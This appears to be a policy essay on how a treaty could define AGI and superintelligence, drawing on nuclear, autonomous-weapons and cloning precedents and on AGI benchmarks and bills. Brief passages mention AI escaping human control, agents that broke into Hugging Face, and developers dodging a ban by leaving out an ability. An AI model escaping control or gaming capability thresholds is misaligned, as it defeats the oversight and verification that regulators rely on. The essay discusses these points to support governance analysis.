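A numerical limit can also become a target. The 1922 naval treaty allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with eight-inch guns, and the signatories then built many cruisers of almost exactly that size. Some secretly exceeded the limit. Even navies that had wanted the treaty behaved this way, and Hernández expects the same of AI companies.

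### Figures that people mistake for treaty limits

Hernández wants AI rules to be as exact as the plutonium quantities in nuclear treaties, but three of the best-known numbers in nuclear arms control do not come from treaties.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 150 kilotons | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Legally limits underground weapon tests |
| 8 kg of plutonium | International inspection practice | Helps inspectors set their goals |
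| 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | International inspection practice | Helps inspectors set their goals |
| 500 kg carried 300 km | Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement | Marks the missiles that members should be most reluctant to export |

The NPT sets no limit in kilograms. It requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material, under separate agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's safeguards glossary lists the plutonium and uranium figures as "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the smallest amount for which inspectors cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for material lost in manufacture. Inspectors plan their visits to detect any diversion of that much material.

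The 25 kg figure for highly enriched uranium refers only to the uranium-235 it contains, though people often misquote it as the total weight of the uranium. Uranium counts as highly enriched once it contains 20% uranium-235, and at that level one significant quantity is 125 kg of uranium.

Neither figure separates legal from illegal conduct. A country that diverts 7 kg of plutonium to a bomb program has broken the treaty, while Japan complies with it despite having several tons under inspection. Moore (2025) explained in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that a bomb can also be made with less than these amounts. The U.S. Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore wrote that if the IAEA adopted that number, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so any change is politically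 sensitive.

The missile figures come from guidelines that seven governments adopted in 1987 and others joined later. The original seven chose 500 kg as the approximate weight of a simple nuclear warhead. The guidelines cover only exports, so a member can own any number of larger missiles. Russia has marketed an export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg, just under both limits. Each member also interprets the guidelines for itself, so the United States did not need the other members' consent when it announced in 2020 that it would treat slower drones more leniently.

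So the NPT is poor evidence that nuclear treaties succeeded through exact definitions. Its negotiators agreed on a broad prohibition and left the measuring to the IAEA. MIRI's drafters made the same point in their annotations and suggested that many of their own figures would belong outside the treaty. But the IAEA could not plan inspections without its numbers. A ban can work without defining the banned object if inspectors can count something closely connected to it.

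### Autonomous weapons

Definitions have sometimes delayed negotiations for years. Since 2014, states have discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Several governments began with definitions that excluded everything they owned. The British Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for systems that could understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no weapon could do. In 2018 China proposed limiting the term to weapons that combined several features, including being impossible to stop once started. China could then support a ban on using such weapons without giving up any that were militarily useful.

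The expert group later moved to a plainer description. Its draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), describes weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of the target in advance. Engineers can test whether a weapon fits this description because it depends on what the weapon does. But the description is broad and would arguably cover the automatic guns that warships have carried for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, so negotiators would still have to decide which autonomous weapons to ban and which to regulate.

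Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reported that delegates also argued over the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The group of experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair (United Nations transcript, 2026). Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the parties had agreed on the basic elements for defining autonomous weapons.

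This agreement was weaker than it sounds. Türkiye put on record that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standards, and that the group's work should not be the basis for a binding treaty, according to another United Nations transcript. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?". The group's mandate was to propose elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding, which makes a definition much easier to accept.

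In November the parties met in Geneva to decide what to do next. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on rules. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. Activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributed the outcome to opposition from those two countries. Critics of a superintelligence ban can cite the years it took to define the weapons. But the parties had largely settled the definition before the talks stalled, so the November outcome was not a failure to define them.

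### Human cloning

The UN's attempt to ban human cloning by treaty failed because governments disagreed about how much to ban. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a convention against reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby with the same genes as an existing person. Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning. But the United States, Costa Rica and others also wanted to ban research cloning, in which scientists create a cloned embryo for its stem cells and never implant it. Britain, Belgium and others wanted to keep that research legal.

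Reproductive cloning and medical research on cloned embryos both begin when a scientist moves the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. A ban on this step would stop reproductive cloning early, but it would also stop the research. A ban only on implanting the embryo would allow the research, but somebody might illegally implant a cloned embryo kept in a laboratory. Negotiators would face a similar choice over AI research that could lead either to useful products or to superintelligence.

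In 2003 a UN committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the question. The General Assembly gave up on a convention and in March 2005 adopted a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Governments that regarded an embryo as a human life could read this as a total ban, while others could read it as a ban on reproductive cloning alone. Britain voted against the declaration and continued to permit the research.

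The narrower convention might well have passed if its supporters had been able to separate the subjects. A ban on superintelligence could fail for the same reason if its supporters insist on including AGI, because some governments that would give up superintelligence may want to keep AGI.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Negotiators of the 1996 test ban could leave "nuclear explosion" undefined because they agreed about nearly every case and disputed only tiny hydronuclear experiments. Governments had set off about 2,000 nuclear explosions by then, and physicists understood the chain reaction and could recognize an explosion from its seismic waves and radioactive traces. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so negotiators who left that word undefined would have no agreed examples, and they might disagree about systems far more important than a hydronuclear experiment.

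The IAEA's numbers also depend on experience. When engineers settled on 8 kg of plutonium, they could reason from a real weapon, the Nagasaki bomb, which contained about 6 kg. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which presents MIRI's fifteen-article draft, concedes that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, and deliberately proposes low limits for that reason. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher, one of the drafters, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where a driver who can't see the edge should brake early. But other governments may doubt that the danger is near.

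The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 is a partial precedent for banning something largely hypothetical. It forbids the hostile use of techniques that manipulate natural processes with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". American forces had seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to wash out supply routes, but the negotiators also had in mind artificial earthquakes and tsunamis, which nobody knew how to cause. They defined the forbidden techniques partly by their results, and recorded outside the treaty text that "widespread" meant several hundred square kilometers and "long-lasting" meant months. So states can ban a weapon before it exists and define it partly by the harm it would do. This ban was easy to keep, though, because no government was close to having such a weapon and no companies were spending billions to build one.

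The test ban allows a state to prepare for a nuclear test, as long as it does not carry one out. Negotiators rejected a proposal to ban preparations, partly because they found them too difficult to define and too costly to verify. They could accept this gap because the world would still be able to respond to an illegal test. A superintelligence ban would probably have to cover preparations, which the test ban negotiators found too hard to define even for a weapon they understood.

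Scher lists further differences. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build most advanced AI. Nuclear power and nuclear bombs are fairly easy to tell apart, but the abilities that make an AI more useful also tend to make it more dangerous. AI also has more money at stake. Scher compares the CFC market, worth about $10 billion when governments agreed to phase out these ozone-damaging chemicals, with the chipmaker Nvidia, valued at $4 trillion in 2025. Comparing a market's sales with a company's stock market value exaggerates the gap, but AI companies have more to lose from a broad definition than CFC manufacturers had.

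One of his differences favors a ban. A nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over rivals, whereas a superintelligence might, as Sobel also argued, endanger the country that built it. A government that believed this would have little reason to look for gaps in the definition, but one that expected to control the system would have strong reason to.

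## Artificial general intelligence and the meaning of "general"

Governments that wanted to ban superintelligence would have to decide whether to ban AGI as well. A treaty that bans both may forbid products that people already use, but one that leaves out AGI may let companies develop systems just short of superintelligence. Governments would first have to agree on what AGI is, and much of the disagreement comes from the word "general".

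### What "general" leaves open

A model might draft contracts better than most lawyers and write good software, but lose track of a customer's order over the course of a month. Whether it is AGI depends partly on which tasks count. Some definitions include all mental work and others only paid work. Most leave out physical work.

Whether a model counts as AGI also depends on how many of those tasks it must do well. A model that fails at something important could still qualify if the definition requires only most of them, whereas requiring all of them would exclude a model with a single odd weakness.

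Whether an AI counts as AGI also depends on which people it is compared with. Almost any chatbot translates Finnish into Korean better than a randomly chosen adult, who probably speaks neither language, but beating a professional translator is much harder. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists one definition that requires AI to outdo "the smartest humans" at every cognitive skill. By that standard, AGI would be hard to tell apart from superintelligence.

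Finally, people disagree about whether a general system must be able to learn things that nobody trained it to do. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts a 2019 argument by the AI researcher François Chollet that high scores on standard tests show skill rather than intelligence. Enough training data can produce that skill, much as a student can pass an exam by memorizing past papers without understanding the subject. Chollet's ARC tests therefore use unfamiliar puzzles. In ARC-AGI-3, a model must work out the rules of a new environment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Astra has since overtaken both, but their scores show that a model can be useful in an office and still do very badly on new tasks.

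### A formula for universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid these disputes by leaving people out of the definition altogether. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they express it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

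| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, which is the machine or person being measured |
| μ | One environment, such as a maze or a card game |
| E | All the environments that a computer program could simulate, with rewards scaled so that the total in each is never more than 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment |
| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment |
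| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight given to that environment, which halves with every extra bit |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

In each environment, the agent acts, sees what happens, receives some reward and acts again. Nobody tells it the rules, so it has to learn them. Its score is the total of its expected rewards, weighted so that a simple environment like noughts and crosses would count for far more than a complex one like a flight simulator. An environment that takes a 10-bit program to simulate has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

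The formula resolves most of the ambiguity in "general". It covers every task a computer could simulate, requires learning and needs no comparison with people. But a ban would also need a minimum score at which a system counts as general, and the mathematics provides no basis for choosing one.

A larger problem is that nobody can compute the score. To know K for an environment, someone would have to show that no program shorter than the best one found so far simulates it. That would mean finding out what every shorter program does, but some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. A researcher can keep improving the estimate by finding shorter programs without ever knowing whether it is final. The sum also runs over infinitely many environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls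 the measure "only asymptotically computable" and presents a prototype test that approximates it.

An approximation might be good enough for a treaty if everyone accepted the weights, but the weights depend on program lengths, which vary with the programming language. Two governments that chose different languages could therefore rank the same machines differently. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects the weights' basis in Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. The environments that matter most to a treaty, such as a military command or a chip factory, are very complex. The formula would be among the definitions least useful to an inspector, even though it is the most exact one available.

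### The "Levels of AGI" grid

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed a grid for classifying AI systems instead of a single threshold for artificial general intelligence. They took the idea from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. The rows show how well a system performs, and the columns show whether it is narrow or general. General systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

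| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the middle of the range of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A narrow system can reach a high level of performance, such as the "virtuoso" level of AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players of the board game Go. To be rated at a given level, a general system has to perform at that level on most tasks, measured against people who have the relevant skill. A chatbot translating Finnish into Korean, for example, would be compared with people who know both languages.

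Morris and colleagues also rated systems by what they can do, whether or not anyone has put them to use. This choice would suit a treaty, because a company could otherwise avoid a ban by keeping its most powerful model to itself.

The grid gives performance in exact percentiles but doesn't list the tasks, so people can still disagree about where a system belongs. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), models from around 2024 count as "Emerging AGI" on the grid, while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* places them under "Competent" narrow AI. Both readings have some basis in the original paper, which found chatbots competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays, but only emerging at most others.

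Later researchers have mostly revised the columns. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who wrote *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, objected that the grid treats generality as all or nothing. They proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) added a "broad" column between narrow and general. A follow-up to the grid, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), addresses the missing list of tasks with a taxonomy of the human mental abilities that an AGI should match. It criticizes earlier tests for covering too few of these abilities and comparing AI with people too loosely.

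These changes make the grid better for describing AI but harder to use as the basis for a ban, because a ban needs a single threshold and each new column adds another place where negotiators could set it.

### Ten abilities and a score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed attempt at a measurable definition. It defines AGI as AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI progress, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI. People with very different views on AI can evidently agree on a definition, at least when it has no legal consequences.

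The definition relies on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which psychologists developed by studying what test results tend to rise and fall together. One standard version lists sixteen broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and drew up a list of ten for machines, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

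| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving an unfamiliar problem | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Keeping track of a changing list | 2% | 4% |
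| Long-term memory storage | Remembering last week's correction | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing them | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Spotting what is wrong in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Recognizing speech and rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading or reacting quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The total doubled in about two years, but GPT-5 still scored zero for storing new long-term memories. It might be brilliant in one conversation but unable to build on it in the next. Newer scores are hard to find. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still used the 2025 table, although several generations of models had appeared since.

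An advantage of this approach for a treaty is that a company cannot quietly drop the abilities its model fails, because psychologists drew up the list long before the argument about AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this point, but also finds that the definition does not settle whether a model passes if it performs well only when a person prompts it at each step. Under a ban, the answer could decide whether a chatbot that never acts by itself is legal.

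Testers would also need more exact instructions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks that anyone can assess by hand, and they encourage people to add the best tests available at the time. This keeps the definition up to date, but an American and a Chinese laboratory could both follow it faithfully, choose different tests and reach different total scores for the same system.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the total is an ordinary average and proposes a measure that also accounts for how even the abilities are. A model with full marks for nine abilities and none for memory would score 90%. An average that multiplied the ten scores together would have given GPT-5 zero. Only a perfect model reaches 100% by either method, so the choice doesn't affect what counts as AGI, but it would matter a great deal if negotiators set the limit below 100%.

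A treaty that used Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score would probably have to set its threshold below 100%. At 100%, a system that could design new weapons and run a company would not count as AGI if it failed the auditory test of rhythm. A developer could even keep a model legal by deliberately leaving out that ability. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the score to measure how close AI is to a human mind, not how dangerous it is, and a model can become dangerous well before it has the full range of human abilities.

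### "Most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's charter, first published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on economic performance, so a highly autonomous system that did most jobs better than humans would qualify even if it had a poor memory or could not hear.

"Most" could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages earned. The charter doesn't specify which, and it doesn't exclude physical work. Cleaning, building, nursing and farming employ a large share of the world's workers, so a ban based on this definition might not apply until robots were good at them.

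The meaning would also shift over time. Two centuries ago most people worked on the land. Modern farm machinery outperforms people at nearly all of that work, but it isn't considered close to AGI because the economy has moved on to other work. If AI makes bookkeeping almost free, bookkeeping will also become a smaller part of economically valuable work, and the remaining work will be whatever AI does badly. A company could therefore argue for years that its systems did not yet outperform humans at "most" economically valuable work.

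The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in a October 2025 paper of the same name, measures part of this. AI agents attempt real freelance projects in areas such as game development, architecture and video animation. People then compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 41.3%. GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

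If progress continues at anything like that pace, an AI will soon do more than half of these projects acceptably. That would not show that it outperforms people at most economically valuable work, because the index leaves out jobs that involve a team, a long client relationship or physical work, and "at least as good" is a lower standard than "outperform". But the index is based on delivered work, which is harder to fake than an exam result. The drawback for a treaty is timing, because an examiner can only run the index on a finished model, and a definition that no AI met in 2025 could cover the leading products a year or two later.

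### The OpenAI-Microsoft contract

The charter definition came under strain after Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its "pre-AGI technologies", because both companies then had a financial stake in when AGI would arrive. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows what happened to the AGI clause in their agreement.

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a test for AGI in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The test defined AGI by profit rather than mental ability, which suited the companies because they mainly wanted to know when Microsoft's rights would end.

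The test describes AGI poorly. A system that only chose advertisements might earn $100 billion, while a highly capable system would earn nothing if OpenAI never released it. The number is also less exact than it looks, because the words "could generate" mean that someone would have to forecast the profits.

In October 2025, the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In February 2026, they announced that the definition and the process remained the same. On 27 April, they agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's license now runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. According to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), Brockman confirmed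 in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

The two companies had excellent lawyers, a shared commercial interest and full access to the technology. They tried to use a number and a panel to settle what counted as AGI, but eventually agreed to a contract that used fixed dates and did not depend on the term. Governments that distrust each other probably won't find AGI easier to define. This history doesn't prove that AGI is undefinable, since the companies may have changed the deal for other reasons, such as OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers.

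The contract also gave OpenAI an incentive to declare AGI early, because that would have freed it from obligations, and the panel was there to check such a claim. Under a ban, the incentive would be reversed. No developer would volunteer that it had built AGI, so an expert panel would have to prove that a company had done so while the company's own engineers testified that it had not.

### Definitions in legislation

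In July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604*, a U.S. Senate bill to set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee at the Department of Defense. The bill defines AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems built for specific tasks.

That December, Congress established a version of the committee in the annual defense bill as the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, without the earlier definition of artificial general intelligence. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) uses the term several times, but its definitions cover only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem". Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, also notes that an earlier version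 had defined the term.

The omission does little harm because the committee only has to study, plan and report. Congress also asked for a policy on systems that "approach or achieve" AGI and, more broadly, on any more advanced than existing ones, so officials can start work without deciding where AGI begins. It is unclear whether anyone has started. The committee was due to be set up by 1 April 2026, but Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by the end of June that it existed, although the department was not obliged to announce it.

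The European Union's AI Act of 2024 partly defines generality, but for a different purpose. It regulates any "general-purpose AI model", meaning one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. The Act does not define "significant generality", but an introductory note suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data in the usual way for language models, should count. Later guidelines from the European Commission add an indicative figure for training computation and exclude models trained only to transcribe speech, however large they are.

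The EU's definition of a general-purpose model doesn't compare the model with people, so even a fairly weak chatbot can qualify. Dozens of companies make such models. So broad a category is workable for the EU because the basic duties are light, mostly documentation and a copyright policy. A treaty that banned general-purpose models in this sense would outlaw most of the AI industry.

The Act also imposes stricter duties on the most powerful general-purpose models, defined as those with capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The comparison is again with other AI. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market. This exclusion makes sense in a law about products, but in a ban on AGI it would exempt models still in the laboratory, where the first AGI is likely to appear.

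### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

In demonstrations for its launch on 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra formatted a legal contract, built a 3D game and booked a tennis court. It also helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. Brockman told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

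Journalists disagreed about whether OpenAI had claimed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that OpenAI considered Astra the likely onset of AGI, while Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reported that OpenAI was not officially calling it that. The education writer Stefan Bauschard called it "Proto-AGI". He argued in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026) that the public evidence did not yet show that Astra outperformed humans at most economically valuable work.

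The definitions give different answers too:

| Definition | Is Astra covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU "general-purpose AI model" | Yes | It performs a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into products |
| S. 2604: "potential to match or exceed" people across most cognitive tasks | Arguably yes | "Potential" is a low standard, and the bill names no tasks or people |
| Levels of AGI, Emerging | Yes | Even chatbots from 2023 qualified |
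| Levels of AGI, Competent | Disputed | It depends on which tasks count |
| OpenAI's charter | Not shown | It matched professionals on about a fifth of freelance projects |
| Reported $100 billion profit test | Not shown | It depends on a forecast of profits |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 100% | Probably not | One weak ability is enough to fail |
| Legg and Hutter's formula | No answer | It has no passing mark, and nobody can compute the score |

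The results for Fable 5.2 would be much the same, although its higher score on freelance work brings it closer to the charter's definition. Two people could watch Astra work for a month, agree on everything it did and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define the term differently.

The American bill, from Sanders and Casar, would cover systems that already match human performance across a broad range of tasks and those that "can easily be modified" to do so. This closes a gap, because a developer could otherwise sell a slightly weakened model with instructions for restoring it. But a judge would have to assess versions of the model that nobody has made.

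### The case against the concept, and a reply

Some researchers conclude that people should stop using the term "AGI". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that it creates an illusion of consensus, in which researchers, companies and officials appear to share a goal while pursuing different things. They also object that the vagueness of "general" lets people put off hard decisions about what a system is for and whom it should serve. They want researchers to set more specific and more varied goals.

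Their criticism is aimed at research policy, so it doesn't show that a ban is unworkable. Their advice to be specific would help anyone drafting one. But the illusion of consensus is a serious danger in a treaty. Two governments could sign a ban on AGI believing they had agreed, and discover years later that one meant Astra and the other meant a machine with every ability of an educated adult.

In their essay *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not expect AI's effects to change suddenly at any threshold, because businesses take years to adopt a new technology and reorganize around it. A company's announcement that it has built AGI would therefore give governments no particular reason to act. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear test, which was unmistakable to everyone present.

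Narayanan and Kapoor are persuasive about the economy. Offices opened as usual the morning after Brockman's announcement. Their argument is weaker against supporters of a ban, who fear that a system could escape human control, because that could happen before businesses adopt it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, did not need customers to do so. Still, whether those agents were AGI made no difference to the incident, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the label isn't what governments should be watching for.

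Defenders of the term can reply that most useful concepts have disputed edges. Doctors and philosophers have long argued about when a person dies, but the dispute rarely affects murder trials because the victim is almost always plainly dead. Similarly, a satnav is plainly not AGI, and a machine that could do every office job plainly would be. Hart's distinction between core and penumbra suggests that such clear cases could be enough for a law.

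The comparison with death also shows when an imprecise concept stops being enough. Once ventilators could keep a heart beating after the brain had stopped working, doubtful cases became common, and transplant surgeons needed to know whether these patients were dead. American states then passed laws that defined death to include brain death. The old concept still had meaning, but it left too many real cases in doubt.

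AGI is in a similar position. Ten years ago, the term's vagueness hardly mattered, because no system came close to meeting any serious definition. In late 2026, the best-known AI products meet some definitions but not others. The dispute may fade again if later systems meet all of them, but a ban has to work before then.

### What a ban on AGI would catch today

A treaty worded like S. 2604 would probably cover Astra, Fable 5.2 and their closest rivals on the day it took effect. Governments would have to withdraw products that companies and public services already rely on. They could not recall models whose makers had published the parameters, since anyone might have kept a copy. Prosecutors would use Brockman's remarks as evidence, and other executives would learn to avoid the term.

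A treaty that banned only systems with full marks on all ten abilities would probably cover none today. It might still cover none after companies built systems far better than people at research and persuasion, if each system kept some minor human weakness. The definition in OpenAI's charter would fall somewhere in between. It may not cover any system yet, but it could begin to do so during the life of the treaty, and nobody could identify the date without arguing about the economy.

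All of these definitions would miss some of the harder cases. A system that was superhuman only at designing better AI would not be general, so a ban on AGI would allow it. A training run in progress has no abilities to test, so its developers might not learn that they had broken the law until it finished. A small model distilled from a large one is less of a problem, because a definition based on ability applies to it however cheaply it was trained. The definitions would cover a team of agents only if the treaty counted the team as one system, which none of them makes clear.

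Governments could avoid much of this by comparing new systems with existing AI instead of with people, as Congress and the EU have both done in part. The NPT let countries keep nuclear weapons if they had tested one before a set date. An AI treaty could similarly name the models available on a certain day and forbid anything substantially more capable. That would leave Astra legal and remove the need to decide whether it is AGI. But it would stop progress at an arbitrary point, and companies slightly behind on that day would resent it. Both sides would also still need an agreed test for "more capable".

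## Superintelligence and the comparison with human ability

A ban limited to superintelligence would spare governments the argument over whether Astra is AGI, because hardly anyone thinks Astra far exceeds people at nearly everything. But most definitions of superintelligence still compare AI with people, so negotiators would have to decide which people and tasks to use in the comparison, and how large a lead AI would need to count as superintelligent.

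### The wordings side by side

The term gets much of its present meaning from Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* applied it to any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom is a philosopher and was describing a possibility, so he did not need a test that an inspector could apply.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement has a similar description in its preamble, but the sentence calling for a prohibition uses the word "superintelligence" without defining it. A March 2026 draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), which would halt the construction of AI data centers, quotes that call. On its own, the quotation includes what could end the ban but doesn't specify what the ban would cover.

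MIRI has used two definitions of superintelligence. One describes AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The other, in Article II of the draft treaty published with the book *If Anyone Builds It*, describes AI so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

| Text | Compared with | Range of work | Lead required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans | "Virtually all domains of interest" | Great |
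| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | "All humans" | "Essentially all cognitive tasks" | Significant |
| MIRI, comparative wording | Humans | All cognitive tasks | Any |
| MIRI, draft treaty | Humanity as an opponent | Whatever the plan needs | Enough to destroy humanity |
| S. 2938, 2025 | Humans | Most domains | None |
| ControlAI's draft of the British bill | A state's defenses | Whatever the attack needs | Enough to overcome them |
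| Sanders and Casar, summary of 3 September 2026 | Humans | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | None |
| Sanders and Casar, bill as reported from 23 September | Humans | Most domains or tasks | Any |

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 in 2025. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work by itself for long periods in open-ended environments, match or exceed human performance across most domains, and potentially modify itself to escape human control. Senator Rounds's S. 2604, from the same year, used almost the same comparison with people to define AGI, so the two bills gave different names to much the same level of ability.

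The overlap matters little in S. 2938 because the bill does not ban superintelligence. According to Congress Docket's summary, it would set up a testing program at the Department of Energy and help Congress assess the risks.

The British bill would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems", according to Stan. "Operation" extends the ban to people who run a system somebody else built. ControlAI's draft uses a test based on what the system could do to the country's security, rather than a comparison with people.

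### Why the word "match" would ban AGI too

In their summary of 3 September, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Under that wording, an AI that does bookkeeping, legal research, programming and other office work only as well as a competent professional would qualify, and its builders could go to prison. Many people would call such a system AGI rather than superintelligence.

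The bill that the sponsors unveiled on 23 September apparently no longer included the word "match". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, described the bill text as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. ABC News and Roll Call also reported that the system would have to exceed human cognition. If so, an AI that only equaled professionals would fall outside this part of the definition.

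The range of work also seems to have narrowed. If examiners listed 200 kinds of mental work, 40 might count as "a broad range", but "most" would require at least 101.

Removing "match" may exempt fewer systems than it seems to. Bostrom used the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. If an AI drafts a contract as well as a lawyer, but in a minute instead of a day, a court could reasonably find that it exceeds human performance. Computers are usually faster than people at anything they can do, so an AI that equals people in quality without exceeding them in speed may never exist. Drafters who want to permit AGI would need to specify whether speed and cost count.

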